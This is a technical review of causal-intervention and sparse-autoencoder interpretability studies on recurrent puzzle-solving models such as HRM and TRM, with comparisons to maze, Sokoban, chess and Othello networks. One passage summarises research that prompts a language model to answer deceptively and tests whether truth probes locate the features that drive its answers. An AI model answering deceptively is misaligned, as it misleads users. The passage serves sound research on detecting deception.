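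The small number of active features in the dictionary makes it more plausible that the SAE itself causes the accuracy loss. Only 249 of the 2,048 features are active more than 0.1% of the time, so a random 50 from the whole dictionary would include about six of them. Based on Rodrigues and Kang's activity counts, fewer than three of the 50 would be active at a typical cell. Removing so few active features shouldn't lower accuracy by more than three points, or by as much as removing the 50 most active features does.

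Random removals do much less damage in experiments that keep reconstruction error out of the comparison. Hoang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2B on tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, using only examples it had answered correctly. They removed features that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples and compared them with random sets matched for how often and how strongly they were active. After the random removals, the model still got 92–99% of the examples right on average. On one task, removing nine chosen features cut its accuracy to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% for the matched sets. (The chosen features did less damage with a ReLU SAE, the type used on HRM. There the losses ranged from 4 to 29 points, compared with 27 to 82 for the other two types.)

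*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar contrast, but with a classifier that reads SAE features directly, so both the baseline accuracy and the accuracy after removal depend on the SAE. Removing the 50 features with the largest weights lowered accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%. After removing 50 random features instead, accuracy was 19.2%.

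The ARC-AGI-2 result also fits a shared cause. Both removals improved accuracy, by 1.27 and 1.28 points. Two different sets of features seem unlikely to have been lowering accuracy by almost the same amount. It seems more likely that HRM does slightly better on this task when it works from the SAE's copy.

### How the random features were chosen

Removing random features seems to do some harm beyond what the SAE's copy causes. Leaving aside the odd results for 32 features, the harm from random removals on Sudoku grows from 2.13 points with 16 features to 3.42 with 50 and 4.44 with 64, while the harm from the copy should stay the same however many features are removed. If these runs used the same SAE and puzzles, and removing random features doesn't help HRM, then the copy accounts for at most 2.13 points. That could still be most of the loss at 50 features, but more than a third would come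 from removing the features themselves.

This growth is hard to explain if almost all the random features were inactive. Rodrigues and Kang may have drawn them only from features that are active reasonably often, but they describe them just as "k randomly selected features". The interpretation of the experiment depends heavily on whether they restricted the sample in this way.

If the random features were drawn from all 2,048, the random run mostly measures the damage done by the SAE. The comparison would show that removing the most active features adds little to that damage, perhaps because a feature that is active in most cells carries little information about any one of them. The features that matter could still be a small group outside the top 50, so this result wouldn't be evidence that the computation is distributed.

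If the 50 random features came from the 249 more active ones, about ten of them would also be in the top 50. Two largely different sets of active features would then have done similar harm, which is roughly what you'd expect if HRM spreads its computation widely. So the conclusion could still be right, but it depends on how the random features were chosen, which the paper doesn't specify. A control matched for activity, like the one Hoang and colleagues used, would avoid the ambiguity.

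### SAE features against probe directions

Rodrigues and Kang also conclude that SAE features have more causal influence than probe directions. Removing 50 features lowers scores by about 3 points on Sudoku and mazes, while removing probe directions barely lowers them. They rank both well below interventions on whole states, such as setting z_H to zero at every step, which lowers the Sudoku score by 19.3 points.

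Reconstruction error is an even bigger problem for this comparison. Only one side uses an SAE, so the error alone could account for the entire gap between 3 points and zero. The two sides also remove very different amounts. A typical direction accounts for about 0.2% of a 512-dimensional vector's squared length, and removing 50 features can take out far more.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, made a fairer comparison in a language model. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual true-or-false questions deceptively, and used other researchers' linear probe for truth. They ranked SAE features by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. They then subtracted only the chosen features' contributions from the original activation, which left the reconstruction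 error in place.

Removing features that ranked highly in both lists flipped the model's answer in 13–27% of cases, depending on the number removed. Removing those that ranked highly only for the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, and removing random features flipped it in 1%. The order was the same in five repetitions with different seeds and samples. Removing the probe-only features affected the probe's output much more than removing the shared features did, even though it flipped fewer answers.

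This partly supports Rodrigues and Kang's view of probes, since the features closest to the probe's direction weren't the ones that affected the answer most. But removing them still had more effect than removing random ones. Tiwari and colleagues found a larger effect when they also took the features' activity into account. Removing the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's output flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 whose directions matched best. A probe can therefore help show what a model uses, at least in a language model and when features are chosen by a better method than direction alone.

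### Why activity is a poor guide to importance

Ranking features by activation magnitude assumes that strongly active features matter more to the answer. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a general reason to doubt this. Ordinary data show how a model's output varies with its activations, but removing a feature can change the activations in a direction in which they never vary in that data. Two models could behave identically on all the data but respond in opposite ways to the removal, so no score calculated only from activations and outputs on that data can distinguish them.

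The missing information is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each number in the activation changes. Write h for an activation, Δ(h) for the change that an intervention makes to it and F(h) for the output. Guo and colleagues estimate the intervention's effect as

```
attribution = average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)
```

over many inputs. To remove a feature, Δ(h) is minus the feature's coefficient times its direction. A large coefficient makes Δ(h) large, but the attribution will still be near zero if the output is insensitive to that direction.

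In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An elaborate statistical score ranked one feature first for this task, but removing it barely changed the probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, even though this changed the activation only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it is only an illustration.

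Their broader results support the same conclusion. Across four language models, the gradient correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of the cases where removal had any effect, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on a linear probe. For every model and task, sets of features chosen by attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They didn't test a ranking by activation magnitude, though their theoretical argument covers it. The gradient describes small changes, and it became unreliable when they pushed activations far beyond their usual range.

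Other results suggest that the link between a feature's activity and its importance is weak or even reversed. Tiwari and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between how active a feature was and how sensitive the model's answer was to it. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) compares 20 SAEs of four types. In three types, including the standard ReLU design, rarely active features were more likely to be causally important, with correlations between activity and importance ranging from −0.10 to −0.70. For the fourth type, TopK, the correlation was +0.74. If HRM's ReLU dictionaries are similar, ranking by activity would tend to put the important features near the bottom.

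Rodrigues and Kang acknowledge that features ranked by magnitude "may be the wrong unit for recurrent states", and suggest ranking by attribution in future work. An abstract of the paper on the ICML website refers less cautiously to "why standard interpretability tools fail to understand HRM". That description is too strong. The experiments tested only one ranking, which there was already reason to distrust, and their outcome measure may include a lot of damage from the SAE.

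### What this means for a corridor or box feature

Neither the top 50 features nor a random 50 is likely to include a feature hypothesized to represent a particular corridor. A feature active along one 12-cell corridor is active in about 1% of a maze's cells. If the ranking averages activity over cells, that feature will probably rank below the 38 features active more than half the time and below many of the next 124, active 10–50% of the time. A random draw of 50 from the whole dictionary has a 2.4% chance of including it.

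The feature may not exist in Rodrigues and Kang's dictionaries, because Miyanishi and Morimura found it in separate SAEs trained with a λ a tenth as large.

A score for the whole grid could also hide the effect of a real box feature. Suppose removing such a feature made HRM get one more cell wrong in every ten Sudokus, always in the predicted pair of boxes. Cell accuracy would fall by only 0.12 points, well within the uncertainty of the comparison between the top and random sets. Counting only the errors in those two boxes would make the effect much easier to detect. If removing the feature changed the logits there without changing any digits, cell accuracy wouldn't change at all.

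## Have spatial features passed a causal test in other models?

Some spatial features have passed a causal test, at least for simple facts about a maze. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) switched on SAE features in two maze solvers and could make them plan a route through a wall, as if it had a gap there. Researchers have since run similar tests on networks that play Sokoban and chess, and a few of these tests involved relations between several squares. None involved a corridor or a constraint group, and some rule out alternative explanations much better than others.

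### Mazes written as lists

The two maze solvers read each maze as text, not as a grid. The text lists the connections between cells in random order, with entries such as "cell (1,2) connects to cell (1,3)", each ending in a semicolon. The start and goal follow the list, and the network then writes out the route one cell at a time. The training mazes are at most 6×6 cells and have no loops, so each has exactly one correct route.

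Spies and colleagues trained many such networks and picked two to study, nicknamed Stan and Terry. Both are six-layer Transformers with about 19 million parameters. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry 94.3%. They encode position differently, which matters for the interventions. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the text, while Terry uses a rotary encoding, which represents how far apart two positions are.

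They trained an SAE for each network on the activations after the first of the six layers. These activations have 512 numbers and the dictionaries have 2,048 features, the same sizes as in the HRM studies. Reconstruction error was much less of a problem than it may have been for HRM. Swapping in the SAE's copy left Stan's average error at 6.35, whereas replacing the activations with zeros raised it to 8.61. (The check was less demanding for Terry, whose error rose only from 8.18 to 8.52 with zeros.)

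To find the features for a connection, the researchers first compared mazes with and without it. This didn't always work, because adding a connection can change the route, which also changes the features that represent the route. They switched to decision trees, which classify an example through a short series of yes-or-no tests. They trained each tree to predict whether a connection was present from the SAE features at the semicolon that ends the connection's entry.

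Terry encoded each connection with one feature, while Stan used two, one specific to the connection and one shared by all of them. A second SAE trained on Stan found the same two-part code, which is reassuring because dictionaries can differ a lot between training runs. The code could explain why earlier attempts to edit maze solvers with linear probes failed. A probe's direction mixes the specific feature with the shared one, so editing along it disturbs both.

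### The heads that write the features

The study also has evidence about connections that doesn't come from the SAE. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight attention heads and all four of Terry's attend from each semicolon to the cells named in the list just before it. Stan's three heads divide the maze like a chessboard, with one mostly handling the "white" cells and the other two mostly handling the "black" ones.

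If these heads write the connection features, the directions they write should match the SAE's. In Stan they matched closely, but only after Spies and colleagues corrected for the shared feature, choosing the size of the correction that gave the best match. They also replaced each head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples that lacked the connection. The SAE feature for that connection changed, and the heads that mattered for each part of the maze followed the chessboard pattern. Terry's features also changed, but its heads showed no clear division of labour.

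This shows how the network builds the feature from its input. No comparable account exists for the corridor and box features in HRM.

### Switching connections on and off

The main experiment used 200 examples for each connection. To add a connection, Spies and colleagues set its feature to the highest value they had observed in a small dataset. They did this at every semicolon, because a connection that isn't in the maze has no semicolon of its own. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. An intervention succeeded if the network's route was right for the altered maze. They counted only examples the network had originally solved.

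Suppose the start and the goal are on opposite sides of a wall and the way around takes 11 steps. Switching on the connection through the wall should produce a route of one step. A network that was merely damaged might stop early or wander into a dead end, but it would be unlikely to write exactly the route that the imaginary gap allows. (If the new connection isn't a shortcut, the right route stays the same and a success means little.)

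Switching connections on worked better than switching them off. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. But adding is also the stronger intervention. A 5×5 maze without loops has 24 connections, so adding another writes the feature in 24 places at its maximum strength, while removing one changes essentially one place. The names of the two cells also remain in the text after a removal, so later layers might recover the connection from them, and a backup like this would make a single ablation hard to interpret.

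In Stan, switching on the specific feature worked in 35% of cases, even though the semicolons belonged to other connections. All the removals failed, for a reason unrelated to the feature. In a maze without loops, removing a connection on the route leaves no route, so a removal test has to start from a maze with an extra connection. The extra entry made the list too long for Stan, so it failed on these mazes regardless of any change to the feature. Adding a connection through the feature could still work, because the text stayed the same length.

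The study doesn't report a control with random features, and it shows Terry's success rates only in a chart. The missing control would be a serious problem if the study had measured a fall in accuracy, since almost any disturbance can cause one. It matters less here because a random feature should rarely produce a route through one particular wall. Still, the 35% would be easier to judge if we knew how often random features produce such a route.

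Even without the control, this is much stronger evidence than a readable match. Researchers could work out what the new answer should be before they intervened, and a separate analysis of the attention heads identified the same features. In the HRM examples, researchers know only where the answer changes when they remove a feature.

### A Sokoban network that didn't need an SAE

Stan and Terry make a single pass through their layers for each cell they write. A network more similar to HRM plays Sokoban, a game where the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied this network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. It runs its three layers three times before every move, and each layer stores 32 numbers, called channels, for each square of the grid. As in HRM, the network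 receives the puzzle again during its updates.

They trained TopK SAEs on the 32 numbers at each square and found several readable features, including ones for targets and for the player's next move in each direction. But every readable feature was already present in a single channel. They compared the SAE features with the channels using the F1 score, which is high only if a feature is active in most of the right cases and few of the wrong ones. The SAE features for moves scored 5.9% lower on average than the channels. The gap was largest for moves to the left, at 76.2 against 85.1. For targets, the SAE feature scored slightly higher, at 98.0 against 97.8.

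The SAE therefore added almost nothing, although this may not be true of HRM. The Sokoban network's gates multiply each channel separately, which makes it more likely than a Transformer to store different information in different channels. Still, checking individual numbers first takes little effort, and a claim that an SAE revealed a corridor feature would be stronger if no single number in the state showed the same pattern.

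Taufeeque and colleagues intervened using linear probes rather than SAE features. They made the smallest change to the activation that would raise the probe's score for a chosen outcome, then checked whether the player acted accordingly.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will leave a square | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the player will leave a square | 72.3 | 7.1% |
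| Which box will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |

The probes for the player's direction and the next box are fairly accurate, but editing along them rarely changes what the network does. The box-direction edits often failed because the network avoids pushes that would trap a box. Their success rate rises from 49.3% to 82.5% if an edit counts as successful when any of the three alternative directions works.

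### Editing a plan that spans many squares

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) stopped using probes and inspected all 96 channels by hand. They found that 59 carry the plan. One of these is active on squares from which the player will later push a box to the right. The remaining 37 channels represent immediate moves or the positions of objects, or have no clear meaning.

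Editing the channels for box movements made the player take an alternative action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the probe. For the player's own movements, the rate was 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the probe on the same generous scoring. So the network did use a plan for the player, though someone who had seen only the probe result might have concluded that this plan hardly mattered. The probe's result was weak partly because of its direction, which Taufeeque and colleagues explain also gave weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

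They also compared the effects of removing different channels. Completely blanking a channel can push a network into a state it never normally reaches, so they erased only what the channel had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the rest from the current puzzle.

| Channels whose memory they erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 plan channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the plan channels | 41.3% |
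| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

When both groups had 37 channels, the plan channels mattered about four times as much as the other group. Rodrigues and Kang looked for this kind of difference in HRM and mostly didn't find it. But the Sokoban study grouped channels by what they represent, whereas Rodrigues and Kang ranked features by how active they were. Using channels also avoids reconstruction error, which can obscure differences between sparse autoencoder features.

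Because the plan is easy to read, the researchers could trace how the network builds it. Small filters extend an active stretch of the plan one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In effect, the network backtracks when the plan runs into a wall. The activation there becomes negative, and the same filters pass the negative value back along the path until the dead end is erased from the plan.

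To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative values to be positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant plans and in 48.9% for channels that hold imminent ones. The second figure may be lower partly because negative values in those channels have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions.

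The researchers also used this account to improve the network. In large levels, the plan faded before it reached the target, so they made the filters that carry it 20% stronger. The network could then solve long zigzag levels of up to 25×25 squares, compared with 15×15 before. They found similar channels and filters in four more networks trained from different starting weights.

This is the nearest case to a causally tested corridor representation, because a planned sequence of pushes can run the length of a corridor. But the network has a channel for "push right from here", not a unit for the corridor. In a level with a long horizontal passage, that channel may be active all along the passage. A researcher who saw only that level could easily call it a corridor feature, even though the same channel would be active somewhere else in the next level.

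### Relations between chess pieces

Chess networks provide tests of features that depend on several squares at once. The best controlled test uses Maia-2, which predicts the move a human player with a given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They took a set of known chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and chose the SAE features most associated with each. Then they amplified those features and checked the predicted move on positions they hadn't used to tune the intervention.

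At the lowest ratings, Maia-2 originally chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions. Amplifying the chosen features raised this to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features. At the ratings where Maia-2 originally got a position wrong, 93.7% of its moves ignored the relevant concept, for instance by neither moving nor defending a threatened piece. This fell to 48.6% with the chosen features and 83.8% with random ones.

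The random run is a useful control because both runs pass through the same SAE, so damage from the SAE can't easily explain the difference between them. The control would be weaker if many of the random features were inactive, since amplifying a feature that is at zero may do nothing. The result shows that these features can push Maia-2 towards better moves, but it doesn't establish that Maia-2 normally uses them to find good moves. Retraining only the output layer raised the score to 82.8%, so the steering achieved about two-fifths of that improvement.

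*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests a more precise relation in Leela Chess Zero, a much stronger player. It uses models related to SAEs that approximate the network's own layers with sparse features. One feature is active on squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Whether a rook defends a square depends on the rook's position and on whether anything stands between them, so the feature can't just copy the contents of a single square.

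In their main example, White can checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen. Black's rook is on the same row as the pawn, but a knight blocks its path. Lin and colleagues copied the rook feature's activation from the knight's square to the pawn's, as if the rook defended the pawn. The probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as a chess player would predict, because the rook could then capture the queen.

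In the same position, they removed a feature for White's own pawn on another square. The mating move's probability rose to 90.6%, close to the 91.7% the network gave when the pawn was actually taken off the board. This is an unusually direct check, because the real change to the board shows what the edit should do. But the pawn feature is in the first layer and is active exactly where White has pawns, so it's nearly a copy of the input, like a maze connection.

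Three features in different layers redundantly represented the fact that White's bishop also attacked the pawn's square. Cutting all three off from the bishop's square only lowered the probability of the mating move to 23.35%. Subtracting the features at twice their strength lowered it to 0.7%, but that goes well beyond removing them. These results all come from one position, so they show that such a feature can work as its label suggests, but not how often it does.

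Research on Othello networks has produced more causal results about how they represent the board than about how they represent the rules. In earlier studies, editing a network's internal representation of the board changed its next move to match. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examines whether the activations of OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of moves, can also be used to detect when a move breaks the rules. The paper scores moves by how far the activations shift between one move and the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using SAE features raised this to about 75% for the best of eight SAE types. The paper describes this as a correlation and leaves causal tests to future work, so the evidence is much like a readable match in HRM.

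### From a connection to a corridor

The units in these studies differ in how much the network has to work out for itself.

| Unit | Is it in the input? | Where its feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Maze connection | Yes, as one entry in the list | At the semicolon after that entry |
| Planned push of a box | No | On the square the box will leave |
| Rook's defence of a square | No, but it follows from the position of the pieces | On the defended square |
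| Maze corridor | No, but it follows from the layout | Unknown |
| Sudoku box | No, but it is the same in every puzzle | Unknown |

The success with connections shows that an SAE of the same size, trained on vectors of the same length, can find directions that a maze solver uses. So the mostly negative ablation results for HRM can't mean that SAEs never work on such problems. But the nearest equivalent of a connection in HRM would be a feature for "this cell is open", which, like a connection, is a fact about the input. Even if editing that feature changed HRM's route correctly, the result would not be evidence about corridor features.

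Connection features could be mistaken for a corridor feature. A corridor of 12 cells has 11 connections, and removing the features for all 11 from a network like Terry should disrupt routes through that corridor more than routes elsewhere. A map of the damage could look the same as the map for a corridor feature, even though the network stores only separate facts about pairs of cells.

Another advantage of connections over corridors is that they stay the same from maze to maze. A 6×6 grid has 60 possible connections, and each always joins the same two cells, so a network has room for a feature for each. Sudoku boxes are also fixed, and there are only nine of them, but "this is the top-left box" carries no information about the particular puzzle. A useful feature would have to represent something that varies, such as whether the box still needs a 7, and a causal test would have to change that.

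In the Sokoban and rook examples, the network stores the result of a relation at one square, and the larger shape appears only when a person looks at many squares together. If HRM works the same way, it might represent "a 7 is impossible here" at each cell and have no feature for the box as a whole. This is a guess from two quite different networks, but it seems at least as plausible as a dedicated unit for each box.

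The models also differ in how often they receive their input. Stan and Terry receive the list of connections once, and an edit after the first layer stays in place while they generate the route. HRM might rebuild what an edit removed, because it keeps receiving the puzzle. The Sokoban network also keeps receiving its puzzle, yet edits still changed its next action. But when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering it towards a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it.

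## How does repeated updating complicate a test of one feature?

HRM rewrites the same states with the same weights for up to 16 passes, so it has many chances to recover from an edit, as the Sokoban network often did. If a researcher removes a feature during one pass and checks the answer after the last, the measured effect excludes any damage that later passes repaired.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) defines this kind of intervention for language models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words. Write z_t for the state after pass t and F for a full pass. The researcher replaces z_t with an edited state z̃_t and lets the ordinary updates continue:

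```
z̃_(t+1) = F(z̃_t, x)
z̃_(t+2) = F(z̃_(t+1), x)   and so on
```

Suppose removing a feature makes ten cells wrong, and each later pass repairs a fifth of the remaining damage. If the feature is removed with 15 passes to go, about 0.35 of a cell is still wrong at the end, compared with all ten if it is removed in the last pass. The feature would look nearly 30 times as important in the last pass as in the first, even though removing it did the same immediate damage in both.

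### Erasing a whole state

Rodrigues and Kang set whole states of an HRM to zero at different steps on 1,000 Sudokus. Without this intervention, the model gets 81.8% of cells right. Zeroing z_H at the first step lowers accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, compared with 13.0 at step 12 and 26.0 at the last step. They interpret the growing drop as evidence that z_H holds a solution that improves during the run.

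That is plausible, but repair would also make the loss larger at later steps, because fewer passes remain to fix the damage. The loss doubles between step 12 and step 15, which would fit three passes repairing half the damage. At that rate, zeroing z_H at the first step should cause a loss of only about 0.8 points. The actual loss is 6.8 points, so some of the early damage seems to be permanent, even though z_H can't contain much of a solution at that step.

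Zeroing z_L at any single tested step lowers performance by less than 1 point, but zeroing it at every step lowers performance by 19.3 points, the same as for z_H. Testing z_L only one step at a time would have missed this larger effect.

Intervening at every step doesn't give an upper limit on the damage either. Zeroing z_H at every step leaves 62.5% of cells correct, while zeroing it only at the last step leaves 55.8%. The 62.5% is about what a single-pass Transformer gets, so HRM may be doing roughly what it can do in one pass. Zeroing z_H only at the last step does more harm, perhaps because a zeroed z_H alongside a fully developed z_L never occurs in training.

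### Freezing a state or moving it in time

Rodrigues and Kang also froze one state, z_H, partway through a run. Freezing it near the start lowers accuracy by 9.1 points, and freezing it from step 4 lowers accuracy by 2.0. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the output head reads z_H. If z_H never changes after step 4, the final answer is the step-4 answer, so the experiment measures how accuracy rises over the steps of an ordinary run.

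Freezing z_L has almost no effect, even though zeroing it at every step causes a 19.3-point loss. Replacing z_L with one from a different puzzle also causes only a small loss, 2.3 points at step 4 and 0.1 at the last step. On Sudoku, z_L can apparently be out of date, or even come from the wrong puzzle, without much harm, as long as it isn't repeatedly set to zero. Much of the 19.3-point loss may therefore come from giving the network states unlike any that occurred in training.

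Removing an SAE feature by setting it to zero can have the same problem. Zero is a normal value for a feature that is usually off, but it may be unusual for one that is active in most cells.

A temporal transplant moves a state from one step to another within the same puzzle. Putting the step-9 z_H into step 2 raises Sudoku accuracy by 0.8 points, and putting the step-10 z_H into step 15 lowers it by 0.6. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that later states are better, but the number of passes could explain both results, since the first transplant gives the state seven extra passes and the second takes five away. On mazes, the reported transplants in both directions raise the share of valid paths by 0.2 to 0.8 points, so they don't show whether earlier or later states are better.

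### States from another puzzle

Donor patching on Sudoku shows a much larger effect of z_H than any of these experiments. Rodrigues and Kang used 250 pairs of puzzles, on which HRM normally gets 78.3% of cells right. Inserting the donor's z_H at the last step lowers this by 66.7 points, to 11.6%. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about 11.1% of cells, so HRM's answer is about as close to the right solution as a different puzzle's solution would be. The output moves towards the donor puzzle and overwrites some of the target's clues.

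HRM can't undo the effect of a donor z_H by reading the puzzle again. When the donor state goes in at step 4, HRM still loses 60.6 points, despite 11 more passes with the correct clues. It loses only 13.0 points when z_H is zeroed at step 12, with far less time to recover. A zeroed z_H contains nothing that contradicts the clues, whereas a donor z_H contains a coherent answer to the wrong puzzle, which later passes seem to preserve.

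### Mazes reverse the roles

HRM's answer is a valid path in 24.7% of 300 mazes at step 0 and 88.7% after one more update, and the share then levels off near 93%. Most of the updates happen after HRM has already found a valid path.

The table shows how interventions change the share of valid paths, in percentage points.

| Intervention | z_H | z_L |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroed at every step | −32.5 | −8.5 |
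| Zeroed at step 12 only | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Zeroed at one step, largest loss | −38.5 (last step) | no more than −4.5 |
| Donor state at step 4 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Donor state at last step | −26 | between −43 and −56 |

Zeroing z_L has little effect on mazes, but donor patching z_L has more effect than donor patching z_H at every step tested. These results are compatible because zeroing tests whether the network can manage without the state's contents, and HRM can probably work out a route again from the maze in a pass or two. Donor patching tests whether the contents can steer the answer when they conflict with the maze. So a network may normally follow a state's contents even if it can easily replace them.

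z_L may carry the unfinished path, as Rodrigues and Kang infer, but their probes showed that it also contains the layout. A donor z_L therefore brings in another maze's walls along with its route, and either could ruin the answer. The share of valid paths doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

The two methods can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) tested language models that compute hidden "thoughts" before answering. On a graph task, removing the thoughts lowered one model's performance by 4.8%, but restoring them in runs with a corrupted prompt recovered no performance. The paper suggests that averaging over the full dataset may explain the small loss.

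Measuring the share of correct cells makes maze failures easy to miss. Zeroing z_H at every step lowers that share by only 0.8 points, or about seven of the 900 cells, but lowers the share of valid paths by 32.5 points. Most cells are walls or floor that no intervention changes, and one wrong cell can cut a route. In a TRM studied in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (Krishna, Singh and colleagues, 2026), cell accuracy was higher on average for invalid paths than for valid routes that differed from the stored one. It was 97.5% in the 21 mazes with invalid paths and 96.8% in the 191 with these valid alternatives.

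### Guesses and false fixed points

A fixed point is a state that a full pass leaves unchanged, so that z* = F(z*, x). HRM's one-step training shortcut assumes that the network reaches such a state when it finds the answer. Ren and Liu (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*. On Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, HRM kept a correct answer once it had one. But on trivial puzzles, missing only a row or even a single cell, it stayed stable only about 75% of the time, and it sometimes failed to solve a puzzle with one blank in any pass.

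They attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contains only very hard puzzles. Adding partly solved copies of those puzzles eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

Ren and Liu also followed individual hard puzzles. The error typically fell quickly, stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero almost at once. Averaging over puzzles turns these sudden drops into a smooth decline that looks like gradual refinement. In failed runs, the state either kept changing or settled at a false fixed point, where the answer was wrong but stable.

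One puzzle had both a correct and a false fixed point. Runs that started nearer the correct one solved the puzzle within a pass or two, while runs that started nearer the false one stayed there for many passes or permanently. Ren and Liu counted how many digits were repeated within a row, column or box. Along the path from the false point to the correct one, this count rises slightly before it falls to zero, so the false point is a local minimum. Zeroing z_H at the first step does lasting damage, possibly because it starts the run nearer a false answer.

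Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing, and more guesses improve its accuracy. Taking a vote across nine versions of each puzzle, each with the digits relabelled, raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding votes from ten training checkpoints and using the partly solved training puzzles raised it to 96.9%. Efstathiou and Balwani (2026) likewise found in *Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* that TRM runs separate early and descend into local minima that depend on the starting state. Adding noise to the initial answer and allowing more attempts brought an ordinary TRM close to the best results on Sudoku-Extreme.

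*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) gives an alternative to the "guessing" description, in which such models move towards attractors. These are fixed points or small repeating cycles that draw in nearby states. Huang and colleagues trained a related model with random starting states and added noise to make correct attractors easier to reach. With more passes and restarts, it solved 99.8% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, but they still found puzzles where correct and false attractors coexist. In both accounts, the start of a run can therefore decide the answer.

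Ablating a feature can push a run out of a false attractor as well as into one. If the ablation makes HRM fail 5% of the puzzles it would have solved and solve an equal number it would have failed, overall accuracy doesn't change, even though many outcomes do. If accuracy improves, the feature wasn't necessarily harmful, because a random disturbance might have helped too. Ren and Liu saw arbitrary changes to the state occasionally lead HRM to solve a puzzle it had failed, but they found no consistent way to make this happen.

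### Before and after the solving pass

Krishna and colleagues ran two TRMs, one with attention and one without, on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 passes instead of 16. The attention model had solved 59.2% of the puzzles after 16 passes and 87.5% after 512. The model without attention went from 74.4% to 91.9%. Roughly two-thirds of the puzzles that either model had not solved after 16 passes only needed more passes. The attention model solved these later puzzles at a median of 62 passes, and 859 of the 875 puzzles it ever solved stayed solved.

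These results don't fully agree with Efstathiou and Balwani's finding that failed runs plateau at stable wrong answers. In Krishna and colleagues' runs, the states of unsolved puzzles kept changing a lot from pass to pass. Rodrigues and Kang saw the same in HRM, whose state kept oscillating when it failed a Sudoku and settled when it solved one. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as stable. The error can stay flat while the state changes, and Huang and colleagues' definition of an attractor includes a repeating cycle. A plateau that looks permanent after 16 passes could also end much later.

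To see what happens when a puzzle is solved, Krishna and colleagues lined up the runs by their first correct answer. For late solutions in the attention model, the typical relative change in z_H rose from 0.24 in the pass before to 0.88 in the solving pass, then fell sharply. In 99.3% of these runs, the change in the solving pass was the largest up to that point.

The solving pass would be an obvious time for a feature to matter, but the step at which it occurs varies from puzzle to puzzle. Suppose removing a feature lowers the score by 10 points during the solving pass and has no effect at any other step. If the solving passes are spread evenly over 16 steps, removing the feature at one fixed step lowers the score by only about 0.6 points on average, which an experiment could easily miss.

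Krishna and colleagues also added tiny disturbances, one ten-thousandth the size of the state, in several directions. After the attention model had solved a puzzle, even the direction that grew most at first had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size 16 passes later. Before a solution, disturbances in every direction they tried, including random ones, grew until they were about as large as the state itself. (The model without attention recovered less reliably. There, the fastest-growing disturbance was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 passes, though the estimate is imprecise.)

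An ablation's result may therefore depend more on its timing than on which feature it removes. Once the model has reached a solution, later passes may undo the effect of removing a feature that was essential earlier. Before then, removing almost any feature could change the run's trajectory. This might also help explain why removing the top features did about as much harm as removing random ones in HRM, where over half of the hard Sudokus are still unsolved at the last step. However, the disturbance experiments used TRM, and a different trajectory doesn't always lead to a worse answer.

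### One dictionary for many cycles

If a researcher wants to remove a feature at several steps, the feature also needs to mean the same thing throughout the run. Miyanishi and Morimura trained their SAEs at the final cycle of an early pass. These SAEs might miss features that matter only later in a Sudoku run, as well as features that are active only partway through a pass.

Features in Rodrigues and Kang's Sudoku dictionary peak at different steps. The one that best matches box violations peaks at step 0, and one that tracks whether a digit is correct peaks at step 14. Two features associated with clue cells peak at steps 2 and 13, even though the clues never change. These two features' activity must depend on something besides which cells are clues, perhaps on how far the solution has progressed.

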